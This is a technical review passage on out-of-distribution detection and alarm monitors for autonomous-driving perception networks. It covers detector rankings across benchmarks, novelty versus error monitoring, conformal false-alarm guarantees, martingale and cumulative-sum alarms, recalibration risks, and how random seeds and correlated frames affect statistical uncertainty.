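Ilyas and colleagues submitted three versions of SynOE-OD, their detector trained with synthetic unknown objects, to OoDIS in 2026. ZS-OVOD finds objects from text descriptions without OOD training, and UGainS derives objects from pixel-level uncertainty. The table gives the average precision in percent, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well a predicted box must fit the object, with the rank on each test set in brackets.

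| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynOE-OD, Swin-L | 57.6 (1) | 25.7 (3) | 35.9 (2) |
| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO | 55.6 (2) | 29.4 (1) | 39.2 (1) |
| SynOE-OD, ResNet-50 | 48.8 (3) | 26.9 (2) | 35.3 (3) |
| ZS-OVOD | 48.5 (4) | 22.7 (4) | 22.7 (4) |
| UGainS | 8.1 (5) | 11.7 (5) | 15.6 (5) |

The same detectors rank fourth and fifth on all three test sets, but the order of the top three changes. The best detector on RoadObstacle is only third best on RoadAnomaly, whereas any of the three test sets would be enough to rule out UGainS. Large differences between detectors seem to repeat more reliably than small ones, but five detectors, three of them versions of the same method, are too few to establish a general rule.

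The ranking also depends on the metric. If a box only has to overlap the object by 50%, the Swin-L version falls to fourth place on RoadAnomaly, behind ZS-OVOD. If the required overlap is 75%, ZS-OVOD overtakes the ResNet-50 version on RoadObstacle. Two papers could therefore rank the detectors differently even if they used the same images and predictions.

Ilyas and colleagues give a plausible reason why scores differed between test sets. RoadObstacle and Fishyscapes show small objects on the road from a vehicle's viewpoint, like many of the synthetic training images. RoadAnomaly contains web images with other viewpoints and dense groups of objects, such as a flock of sheep, whereas the training images had at most three unknown objects. These differences explain why all three versions scored lower on RoadAnomaly, but not why the Swin-L version's score fell more than the other two.

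The choice of benchmarks can hide such a difference. In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) review pixel-level methods on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and on LostAndFound-NoKnown, which suits their focus on road obstacles. But both benchmarks concentrate on objects lying in the road, so a method could rank first on both without being good at finding a flock of sheep.

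Ilyas and colleagues also compared the ResNet-50 version with VOS, which generates artificial unknown objects in the network's internal features instead of in images. As a baseline, they took a network trained only on known objects and counted every box it drew as an unknown object. This baseline had a higher average precision than VOS on RoadObstacle (11.3% against 1.4%), RoadAnomaly (2.4% against 2.2%) and LostAndFound (5.4% against 2.1%). VOS found only 16 of the 557 objects in RoadObstacle. It can only classify boxes that the network draws, and the network draws few boxes around objects it has learned to treat as background. Benchmarks that score only the drawn boxes don't count these missed objects.

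SynOE-OD had the highest average precision on all three test sets, between 25.2% and 47.6%. But the baseline had the highest recall on RoadAnomaly, where it found 60.9% of the objects and SynOE-OD found 57.3%. The baseline also produced 6,772 false boxes there, compared with 1,222 for SynOE-OD. Recall does not penalize false boxes, so ranking by recall alone would favor a detector that draws too many.

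### Why the order changes

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors that use vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names, without further training. The familiar images came from 17 datasets, none of them a driving dataset. Every detector had an FPR95 of at least 89% on at least one dataset. In a separate comparison of 13 test settings, changing only the vision-language model changed which detector performed best in seven. In most of those seven, the detectors were not nearly tied.

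The researchers trace the reversals to two kinds of information in the similarities between an image and the class names. The level is the highest similarity. The sharpness is the highest similarity minus the average. Suppose a model has three class names and gives two images these similarities:

| | Similarities | Level | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
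| Image B | 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A detector that uses the level, such as MaxLogit, treats image A as more familiar. A detector that uses the sharpness, such as MCM, treats image B as more familiar. MCM is a softmax-based detector, and a softmax doesn't change if every similarity rises by the same amount. With K class names and a large temperature T, its familiarity score is approximately

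1/K + (highest similarity − average similarity)/(K · T)

The level has dropped out of this formula, so no threshold can bring it back.

On ImageNet, familiar images usually match one of 1,000 class names much better than the rest, which favours MCM. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, the strength of the best match, which MaxLogit uses, separates familiar from OOD images almost perfectly. MaxLogit had an FPR95 of 2% there, compared with 23% for MCM. Even familiar satellite images match none of their class names clearly, and MCM performed close to chance on that data. MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the researchers added ImageNet classes, so a longer class list alone can change how detectors compare.

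Some detectors, such as NegLabel, add a third source of information by comparing each image with unrelated words from WordNet, a large database of English words. Adding these words to MCM lowered its FPR95 by 13.1 percentage points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 38.4 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. NegLabel selected nearly the same words for each dataset, and they covered unfamiliar inputs well only for ImageNet.

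The same reasoning fits the first toy dataset, where the classifier clearly preferred one class even though the OOD points were far from all the training data. It also applies to the detector of Henriksson and colleagues, which measures distances between softmax outputs. Those distances would not change if all 19 logits of a pixel fell by the same amount. The Mahalanobis detector of Tajwar and colleagues could respond to such a change because it works on internal features.

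De la Jara and colleagues propose combining three measures instead of searching for one detector that is best on every dataset. Their method converts a detector's own score, the level and the sharpness to percentiles among familiar images, then uses the lowest. An image at the 60th percentile on two measures and the 1st on the third would therefore count as suspicious. The method reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%, a considerable improvement, though the remaining error is still large. Driving networks with short class lists may need a different combination.

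### Finding unfamiliar inputs and finding errors

The ranking of detectors can change even on the same images if researchers change what counts as a correct alarm. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should catch the network's errors, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a proxy for this. A perfect error monitor accepts exactly the inputs that the network classifies correctly, so whether it should accept an image depends on the network as well as the image.

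One of their examples uses CIFAR-10 images with increased brightness. A network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% after a mild increase and 55.2% after a stronger one. Suppose a test contains 10,000 original images and a copy of each with the stronger increase. The network makes 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the bright copies. A perfect novelty detector flags every bright copy and no original. The table compares this detector with a hypothetical error monitor that flags 90% of the network's errors and 10% of its correct predictions, regardless of brightness.

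| | Perfect novelty detector | Invented error monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Bright images flagged | 100% | 46% |
| Original images flagged | 0% | 15% |
| Network errors flagged | 88% | 90% |
| Alarms that were network errors | 45% | 76% |

The first monitor is perfect and the second is poor when they are judged by novelty, but the second is better in both respects when the same two monitors are judged by error.

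Guérin and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments with 27 OOD datasets and two networks, which gave 54 scenarios. A third of the scenarios involved new classes, a third involved changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and a third involved adversarial attacks. The researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector. Even for new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. For changed conditions and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

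They then compared six real monitors at catching both errors and unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on unfamiliar inputs. ReAct, which limits unusually high values in the network's last layer, showed its benefit most clearly on errors. The researchers used the best possible threshold for each monitor that needed one, so a poor choice of threshold can't explain the difference.

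Ferreira and colleagues had measured something similar a year earlier by letting each monitor cancel the classifier's output. On familiar traffic signs, the classifier alone had a Matthews coefficient of 0.96. Adding a monitor lowered this to 0.64 for outside-the-box, 0.51 for ALOOC and 0.50 for ODIN. ODIN lowered it the most, although it had ranked first most often at detecting OOD images.

### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

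Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution, though they accept that one may want to know this. A softmax-based detector measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose, and a distance-based detector measures whether the network's features for the input are far from those of the training images.

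Training a classifier doesn't reward features that don't help separate its known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require the features that tell cats from dogs, so cats and dogs largely overlapped in the network's features. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Softmax-based detectors can wrongly flag an image of a known class because it is ambiguous, or miss a new object because the network assigns it to a known class with high confidence.

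In a second experiment, Li and colleagues searched the features of ImageNet networks for the directions that best separated familiar images from a particular OOD dataset. Using only these directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. The best distance measure therefore depends on what the car will encounter, and engineers don't fully know that when they choose the measure.

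The researchers call part of the remaining error irreducible because a linear classifier could not completely separate familiar from OOD features, even when trained on both. A nonlinear classifier might separate more, so the result shows that the features make the task difficult but doesn't set a strict limit for every detector.

This criticism applies less to a monitor meant to catch errors. A model's uncertainty between "road" and "pavement" is a poor sign of novelty but may be a good sign that its label is wrong. A softmax-based detector could therefore rank low at detecting novelty and high at detecting errors, although confident mistakes remain a problem for both tasks.

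There are still good reasons to measure novelty. A network without a class for mattresses can't label a mattress correctly, so for new objects every correct novelty alarm is also a correct error alarm. Measuring errors requires the right label for each image or pixel, whereas researchers can test for novelty with unlabelled recordings from a new city. A new version of the network also changes which error alarms count as correct on the same images. The labels in a novelty test stay the same, although the detector's scores may change if it uses the network's features.

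A correct prediction in unfamiliar conditions may also be partly luck. If engineers have evidence of safety only for dry roads, they may want an alarm in heavy rain even when the network is still right. Guérin and colleagues would count that alarm as false. The disagreement is partly about whether the monitor should reject individual predictions or report that the car has left the conditions for which its tests are valid.

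The two goals can coincide in practice. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) compares how well fog is detected in Cityscapes images with how much it lowers the segmentation network's average IoU. Light fog was hard to detect but lowered IoU only slightly, and detection improved as the drop in IoU grew. Novelty scoring counts a missed image with light fog as much as one with dense fog, so a low AUROC may exaggerate the danger. The same relationship might not hold for unknown objects, such as a mattress in the lane, because they are either present or absent, whereas fog varies gradually.

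Guérin and colleagues recommend keeping OOD images and adding them to tests of error detection, which often contain only familiar data. Researchers can then score the same alarms twice, once on whether the image was novel and once on whether the model made an error. Comparing the scores shows whether a monitor earned its rank by catching mistakes or by recognising an unfamiliar dataset.

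## Does an alarm threshold set on one dataset keep its false-alarm rate on another?

An alarm threshold set on one dataset usually doesn't keep its false-alarm rate on another, because a new camera or city can shift the scores of ordinary images while the threshold stays fixed. This matters because an engineer has to choose the threshold before the car reaches new streets. Most of the results so far don't show the problem, because AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on a fixed threshold, and Henriksson and colleagues set new thresholds for each image.

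### Why false alarms can rise when AUROC does not fall

Suppose the scores of familiar inputs are normally distributed with a mean of 0, and those of OOD inputs with a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of familiar inputs. The table shows how the same threshold performs on two other datasets, where a different camera raises or lowers every score by 1.

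| Dataset | AUROC | False alarms | OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.983 | 5% | 91% |
| All scores 1 higher | 0.983 | 26% | 99% |
| All scores 1 lower | 0.983 | 0.4% | 64% |

The difference between a random OOD score and a random familiar score has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √2. It is positive with probability Φ(3/√2), or about 0.983, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Shifting both groups of scores by the same amount does not change this difference.

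The last row may be the most dangerous case. The monitor hardly ever raises a false alarm, which looks like an improvement, but it misses more than a third of OOD inputs. Nobody would notice these missing alarms, whereas drivers would soon complain about the extra alarms in the second row.

### How the frequency of OOD inputs affects precision

The share of alarms that are correct can change between datasets even if the false-alarm and detection rates stay the same. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of familiar ones. The table gives the results for 10,000 images.

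| Share of OOD images | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

If the false-alarm rate also rose to 26%, as with the new camera, precision in the second row would fall below 4%. To reach 95% precision when 1% of images are OOD, the monitor could flag only about 0.05% of familiar images, a hundredth of the original rate.

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of OOD inputs than a car is likely to meet. Of the airport test images that Koutsoukos used, 26% showed the unknown class. Precision on such a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on the road, but engineers can calculate the latter from the detection rate and the false-alarm rate if they can estimate how often OOD inputs occur there.

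### Inductive conformal anomaly detection

Many assurance monitors set their threshold by inductive conformal anomaly detection, which promises a chosen false-alarm rate under certain conditions. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply it to driving in four steps:

1. Engineers split the familiar data into a proper training set and a calibration set.
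2. They choose a nonconformity measure, which gives an input a higher score the less it resembles the proper training set. Any OOD score can serve. Cai and Koutsoukos tried the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder and a second score, from a network that maps familiar images close to a fixed centre. The second score is the distance from that centre.
3. They compute the scores of all n calibration images and store them.
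4. For each new image, the monitor computes a p-value and raises an alarm if it is below a chosen level α, such as 5%.

The p-value shows how unusual the new score is among the calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

If three of 99 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 4%. This is below a level of 5%, so a monitor set to that level raises an alarm.

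The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, which means their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent images from one distribution meet this condition. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the probability of a p-value below α is at most α. This holds for any nonconformity measure, even a random number, so the guarantee doesn't show that the monitor can detect anything.

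The p-value also does not guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate with a new camera. It never rises as the score rises, so comparing it with 5% amounts to comparing the score with a fixed threshold near the 95th percentile of the calibration scores. In the example with normal distributions, a large calibration set from the first dataset would give a threshold close to 1.645 and about 26% false alarms on the second. The theorem would not apply to the second dataset because its images would not be exchangeable with the calibration images.

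*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) presents a detector that tests whether an image's latent variables look normal and independent. It proves that calibrating the detector on familiar data alone is enough to control its false-alarm rate. A poor model of the familiar data makes the detector miss more OOD inputs but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary images from another city, because the calibration data doesn't represent them.

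Even on the original dataset, the false-alarm guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. A company with an unlucky calibration set may exceed the 5% limit for as long as it uses that set. Bates and colleagues propose adjusted p-values that keep to the limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, though the monitor may then detect fewer outliers.

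Cai and Koutsoukos omit the two ones from the p-value formula, as do Ramakrishna and colleagues. The difference is negligible with thousands of calibration images and a level of 5%, but Cai and Koutsoukos used only 127 calibration images in one experiment. An image that scores higher than all 127 gets a p-value of 0 without the ones and 1/128 with them. An exchangeable image has a 1 in 128 chance of scoring that high, so at a level of 0.1% the shortened formula would produce false alarms at almost eight times the intended rate.

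### Martingales and cumulative sums

A false-alarm rate of 5% per image is too high for a car, because at 20 images a second it produces one false alarm per second on average. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine the p-values of several images in a martingale, which works like a gambler's capital in a fair game. The capital starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. If the p-values are uniform, this factor averages 1.

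With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.64 reduces the capital to 62.5% of its previous value, while a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Five images in a row with p-values of 0.01 multiply it by 3,125. If the p-values are also independent, the capital has at most a 1 in 3,125 chance of ever reaching 3,125 times its starting value. The detector averages the capital over all values of ε, so engineers don't have to choose one.

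Successive frames of a video are not independent, however. Suppose a car passes a slightly unusual sign, and ten almost identical frames each have a p-value of 0.05. Each frame multiplies the capital by 2.24, so the ten together multiply it by 3,125. The martingale counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence, although they all show the same sign, and about one in 20 familiar images is at least that unusual.

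Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that on correlated frames the martingale would keep growing even in familiar conditions. For the distance-based score, they compute it over a short sliding window and assume that frames within the window are exchangeable. Ramakrishna and colleagues do the same with a window of 20 images. This prevents endless growth but doesn't restore the guarantee, because 20 nearly identical frames may be exchangeable with one another but not with calibration images from many different moments. The right window length also depends on speed. In the slow simulated drives of Ramakrishna and colleagues, 20 images covered less than a metre of road, but at 50 km/h they would cover about 21 metres.

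For the reconstruction error, Cai and Koutsoukos draw several reconstructions of one image instead of using several frames. They argue that this makes the p-values independent and uniform. But all the reconstructions depend on the same image, so an unusual in-distribution image can lower all the p-values at once. Something like this happened in one of their in-distribution test drives, where the autoencoder failed to reconstruct a speed-limit sign accurately.

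A cumulative sum can prevent an alarm in such a case. It adds up the evidence over time and subtracts a fixed amount δ at each step:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log M_(t−1) − δ)

Here M is the martingale, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit τ. One tested setting was δ = 6 and τ = 156. At that setting, a sign that raises log M to 20 for three frames would increase S by 14 per frame, to 42. S would then return to zero within seven frames if log M stayed at zero. Heavy rain that kept log M at 20 would push S past 156 after 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds.

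Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors on 200 simulated emergency-braking drives, 92 of which had more rain than the training images. At every setting, each detector detected all 92 and raised at most two false alarms in the 108 familiar drives. Raising τ from 42 to 49 in one setting removed both false alarms and delayed detection by about two frames. These results are limited evidence about longer drives. The one familiar drive described in detail lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 drives covered about 13 minutes, and two false alarms would be a rate of nine or ten an hour.

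The researchers searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same 200 drives. The final false-alarm rate therefore depends on this tuning and not on the conformal guarantee. The calibration images also came from the same simulation as the familiar test drives, so the experiment doesn't test calibration on data from another source.

### Testing whole windows

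*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) gives each window of frames its own score. It trains a network to recognise how a short video has been altered, for example by reversing it, shuffling its frames or doubling its speed, and uses the network's error as the nonconformity score. This can reveal a camera frozen on a familiar image, which the earlier detectors were poor at finding because each frame looks normal on its own.

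Kaur and colleagues' proof of the false-alarm limit assumes that the calibration windows and the new window are independent and come from the same distribution. Windows from separate drives may meet this condition, but overlapping windows from one drive do not. Kaur and colleagues say the two earlier detectors also have false-alarm guarantees, but Ramakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that driving images violate the assumption behind a simple p-value threshold.

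CODiT also combines several p-values for each window by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms and assumes that they are independent. This assumption is doubtful, because an unusual window may lower all of them. Sharing one calibration set also makes p-values dependent. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the calibration set determines how every score becomes a p-value, so an unlucky set affects all of them. When Bates and colleagues used Fisher's method to test whether a whole batch of inputs was free of outliers, this dependence raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20.5% for batches three times as large as the calibration set. The effect is tiny for a window of 20 frames and thousands of calibration images, where the similarity between frames is the bigger problem.

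### Thresholds on other tracks and datasets

No one appears to have published an experiment that calibrates a conformal monitor on one real driving dataset and measures its false-alarm rate on another. The closest result on real images comes from a 2018 test by Bevandić and colleagues, in which the Cityscapes version of their detector flagged nearly all of Vistas.

*Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) reports separate alarm thresholds for three simulated tracks. Each threshold applied to an autoencoder's reconstruction error and was meant to flag 5% of the images from sunny drives. The thresholds were 318 for the lake track, 326 for the jungle and 253 for the mountains. If one autoencoder had scored all three tracks, the mountain threshold would have flagged more than 5% of the lake images,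 and the lake threshold would have flagged fewer than 5% of the mountain images. If each track had its own autoencoder, the thresholds would be on different scales and even harder to transfer.

Thresholds on the driving network's own uncertainty varied much more. The jungle threshold was about 22 times the mountain threshold. The printed lake threshold is hundreds of billions of times smaller still, but it has the same leading digits as the jungle threshold, so it may be a misprint.

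Fog causes a similar problem within a single image. Gao, Yan and He (2023), in *ATTA*, added artificial smog to a street scene and found that a leading pixel-level detector gave higher OOD scores to familiar objects. *OoDDINO* (2025) argues that a single threshold works poorly across varied road scenes, and that different detectors produce scores on different scales. It uses two small networks to choose thresholds for each image, one inside regions that probably contain an unusual object and one outside them. This may help on varied scenes, but the networks are also trained on a particular dataset, so their thresholds are not guaranteed to work on another.

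### Recalibration on local data

Resetting the threshold using ordinary images from the new place can restore the false-alarm rate, but the detection rate still depends on how the OOD scores have moved. In the example where every score rose by 1, a threshold of 2.645 brings false alarms back to 5% and still catches 91% of OOD inputs. If the new camera had raised only the familiar scores, the same threshold would also give 5% false alarms but would catch just 64% of OOD inputs.

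*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests this directly, though on small CIFAR-10 images and with a detector of adversarial attacks. A threshold set for 5% false alarms on 5,000 images gave 5.58% on another 5,000 from the same source. The false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% after mild changes in brightness or contrast but was too high under severe pixelation or noise. Recalibrating on images with the same kind of change gave rates between 4.50% and 5.36% in all five conditions tested. Calibration images that match the test conditions this exactly are harder to get for driving, where rain and traffic vary from day to day.

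Other methods adapt the detector itself. DART, the detector in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), updates its reference points for familiar and OOD inputs during use. On ImageNet images with 15 kinds of corruption, its average FPR95 was 40.15 percentage points lower than that of ODIN, the second-best detector. This is strong evidence that DART separates familiar from OOD inputs better, but FPR95 doesn't measure whether a fixed threshold would keep its false-alarm rate.

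### How recalibration can hide danger

Restoring the false-alarm rate is useful only if the driving network can safely handle the images newly treated as familiar. Suppose 300 of 1,000 local images show fog, the network makes errors on 120 of those 300, and the old threshold flags all 300. The engineers then treat all 1,000 images as familiar and raise the threshold until it flags only 50. Even if all 50 alarms fall on errors in fog, the monitor now misses the other 70. The old threshold caught all 120 errors but also raised 180 unnecessary alarms. The new threshold meets its 5% target because the engineers counted fog as familiar, but the network still makes the same errors in fog.

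Automatic adaptation has a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues found that a common method, which makes the network more confident on new images, also lowered the OOD scores of unknown objects. As the network adapts to a street, the monitor could therefore become more likely to miss a mattress lying there. Their own method first estimates how far the image's overall statistics differ from those of the training data, and adjusts the network more when the difference is large. It then separates probable unknown pixels from familiar ones before making the network more confident. It restarts from the original network for each image or batch, so mistakes don't accumulate. They report better detection on several road benchmarks, especially under large shifts, but don't guarantee a false-alarm rate.

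Stocco and Tonella count an alarm as probably false if the car stays close to the centre of its lane or the driving network's uncertainty is low. They retrain the monitor with images from such alarms and set a new threshold. In their simulator, this greatly reduced false alarms, and the monitor could still predict failures several seconds ahead. However, a car can stay in its lane while its perception network misses a pedestrian, and an overconfident network can be wrong with little uncertainty. A car that drives well on a straight road in light rain may also still fail at the next bend.

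Another option is to use the information that conditions have changed to adjust how far the system trusts its predictions. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) describes a function that corrects the predicted probability of staying safe, using a measure of how severe the shift is. If the predictor gives 95% in both clear weather and fog, but the car stays safe in only 70% of foggy cases, the function should return about 70% in fog. To fit such a function, engineers need to know how often the car stayed safe under similar shifts, which they can't learn from unlabelled local images.

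Gradual changes are especially difficult. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and worn sensor mountings among the causes of covariate shift. A monitor recalibrated daily on recent images could gradually stop flagging a failing camera, because each day's images resemble the previous day's. Keeping older data helps prevent this. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) tested a system that detected a change about ten minutes after a real software update and left the decision to retrain to an operator. Retraining on 60% new and 40% old data gave F1 scores of 0.65 on new data and 0.69 on old data. The system still made many errors on both, so an operator would need to check which alarms had disappeared. If the car repeatedly breaks safety rules in the new conditions, Stocco and Tonella would take it out of service and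 retrain the driving network instead of the monitor.

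## How much of the difference between datasets is chance?

Chance probably doesn't explain the largest differences between driving datasets, but it could explain many of the smaller ones. In the four-dataset study, the monitor's AUC was far lower on BDD100K than on Cityscapes for all three networks. On A2D2, DeepLab-ResNet missed the study's requirement so narrowly that another training run or day of filming might have reversed the result. Researchers need to know how much scores vary on a single dataset before they attribute a difference in scores to the dataset.

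### Random seeds and class splits

A number called the random seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees its training images. In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) measured how much OOD results depend on the seed and on the choice of unknown classes. They divided the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, trained a network on the known classes, and tested how well a detector recognised the unknown ones. Researchers commonly repeat this procedure on up to five class splits and report the average.

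Kirchheim and colleagues trained models on five splits of MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, using 100 seeds per split. The AUROC of MSP, the simplest softmax-based detector, varied between splits but also varied significantly within each split. One set of unknown digits could therefore seem harder to detect than another just because of the seed.

They then compared five detectors on four sets of small colour images, with 1,000 random splits per detector and dataset. To imitate a published comparison with five trials, they drew five of these results at random for each detector and noted which detector had the highest average. They repeated this 10,000 times. If five trials were enough, the same detector would win almost every time. ODIN usually won most often, but temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, and OpenMax, which adds an "other" class to the network's output,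 also had a substantial chance of coming first. On Tiny-ImageNet, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, every detector, including the MSP baseline, won more than 15% of the draws, compared with the 20% expected if all five were equally good.

Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many splits it took before a Welch t-test, which compares two averages, found a significant difference in AUROC between two detectors. Five detectors form ten pairs, which makes 40 comparisons across the four datasets. Five or fewer splits were enough in only six comparisons, and in some, 1,000 splits were not enough. Stopping at the first significant result makes false positives more likely, so six may be an overcount.

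These results probably overstate the problem for comparisons that test all detectors on the same splits. The researchers appear to have drawn the five trials separately for each detector, so one detector could score higher just because its splits were easier. But fixing the OOD dataset doesn't remove the variation. With house numbers or random noise as the OOD data, the AUROC of MSP networks trained on CIFAR-100 classes still fluctuated significantly over 1,000 seeds.

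### Retraining on driving data

The images in that study were no larger than 64 × 64 pixels, and there seems to be no comparable study of OOD detectors on driving images. *Encoding the latent posterior of Bayesian Neural Networks for uncertainty quantification* (2020) averaged its OOD results on street scenes over three seeds, too few to estimate the spread well.

The closest evidence comes from monitors that predict collisions rather than detect out-of-distribution inputs. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a car's planned path would lead to a collision. RiskMonitor-T used the planning network's internal features, and RiskMonitor-G also used the predicted positions of other road users relative to the car. The researchers trained four copies of each monitor on nuScenes, with different random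 weights and different subsets of the collision-free examples. With one of the planning networks, AUROC ranged from 78.6% to 81.6% for RiskMonitor-T and from 88.7% to 90.1% for RiskMonitor-G, so the ranking didn't depend on which copies they compared. But the average precision of RiskMonitor-G ranged from 47.6% to 57.4%. Retraining can therefore produce a difference of almost ten points, which could be mistaken for a difference between datasets.

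All four copies used the same planning network, and retraining it could add more variation. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10, restarting its detector caused much less variation than retraining the underlying network.

Testing one trained network on both datasets doesn't necessarily cancel out the luck of its random seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that seeds' performance on one test set barely correlated with their performance on another (3.1%). Its own experiments, on networks' provable resistance to small image changes, gave correlations of 96.3% and 45.5%. A lucky seed's advantage therefore carries over more in some tasks than in others, and how much it carries over in OOD detection on driving data is unknown.

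Results depend on how a network is trained as well as on the seed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 networks and four categories of OOD data. Much of the variance in AUROC came from interactions, meaning that the effect of one factor depended on the others. A gap between two datasets may therefore be specific to the network tested.

Another team can get a different result even with the same trained network. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reimplemented six detectors from a common benchmark and ran them on the same ImageNet network. On OOD images similar to the familiar ones, four detectors came within 0.02 AUROC points of the published values. Another, KL-Matching, scored 1.3 to 1.5 points lower than published because the two teams had fitted it on different images, not because of seeds.

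### How many training runs are enough

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a paper about tools for interpreting neural networks, gives a formula that also suits OOD scores. If researchers train each of two detectors S times, and the scores have a standard deviation of s, the two averages must differ by more than

t · s · √(2/S)

to be significant at the 5% level. Here t comes from Student's t-distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The table assumes that retraining changes the AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.01.

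| Training runs per detector | t | Smallest significant difference in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.009 |

With one run per detector, researchers can't estimate s and have to take it from another source. Three runs give only a rough estimate. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), one image classifier was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than another over three seeds, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.62 to 0.82 points.

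### Why 10,000 frames can be worth 99

Test images vary by chance too. The similarity between successive frames, which inflates a martingale, also makes a test set less informative than the same number of independent frames. The within-drive correlation ρ measures this similarity as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between drives. It ranges from 0, when frames from the same drive are no more alike than frames from different drives, to 1, when every frame of a drive gives the same result.

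For N frames from drives of m frames each, the effective sample size is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would estimate an average equally well. With 20 drives of 500 frames each and a correlation of 0.2 between frames from the same drive, it is 10,000/(1 + 499 × 0.2), or about 99. The table shows how it changes with more frames or more drives.

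| Drives | Frames per drive | Total frames | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 926 |

Doubling the length of each drive barely increases the effective sample size, while spreading the same number of frames over ten times as many drives makes it nine times as large. The formula assumes that any two frames from a drive are equally similar, but neighbouring frames are more alike than distant ones. Researchers should therefore estimate the correlation from their own data.

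Suppose the monitor raises false alarms in 5% of the 10,000 frames. If the frames were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 4.6% to 5.4%, and a rate of 9% on another dataset would look clearly worse. With an effective sample size of 99, the interval runs from about 2% to 11%, so the underlying false alarm rate may be the same on both datasets.

Unknown objects can also repeat across images. According to *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the 1,500 test images of StreetHazards, a simulated dataset, contain only 250 different unusual objects. That is about six images per object. If results for images of the same object had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 images would provide about as much information as 430 independent images.

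### Small test sets

Even independent images leave considerable uncertainty if there are few of them. If a monitor detects x of n OOD images, so that p = x/n, the Wilson interval for its true detection rate is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 95 detections out of 100, this gives roughly 89% to 98%. If the same monitor detects 89 of 100 images on a second dataset, the difference looks like a decline, but a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.12. That is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true detection rates were equal.

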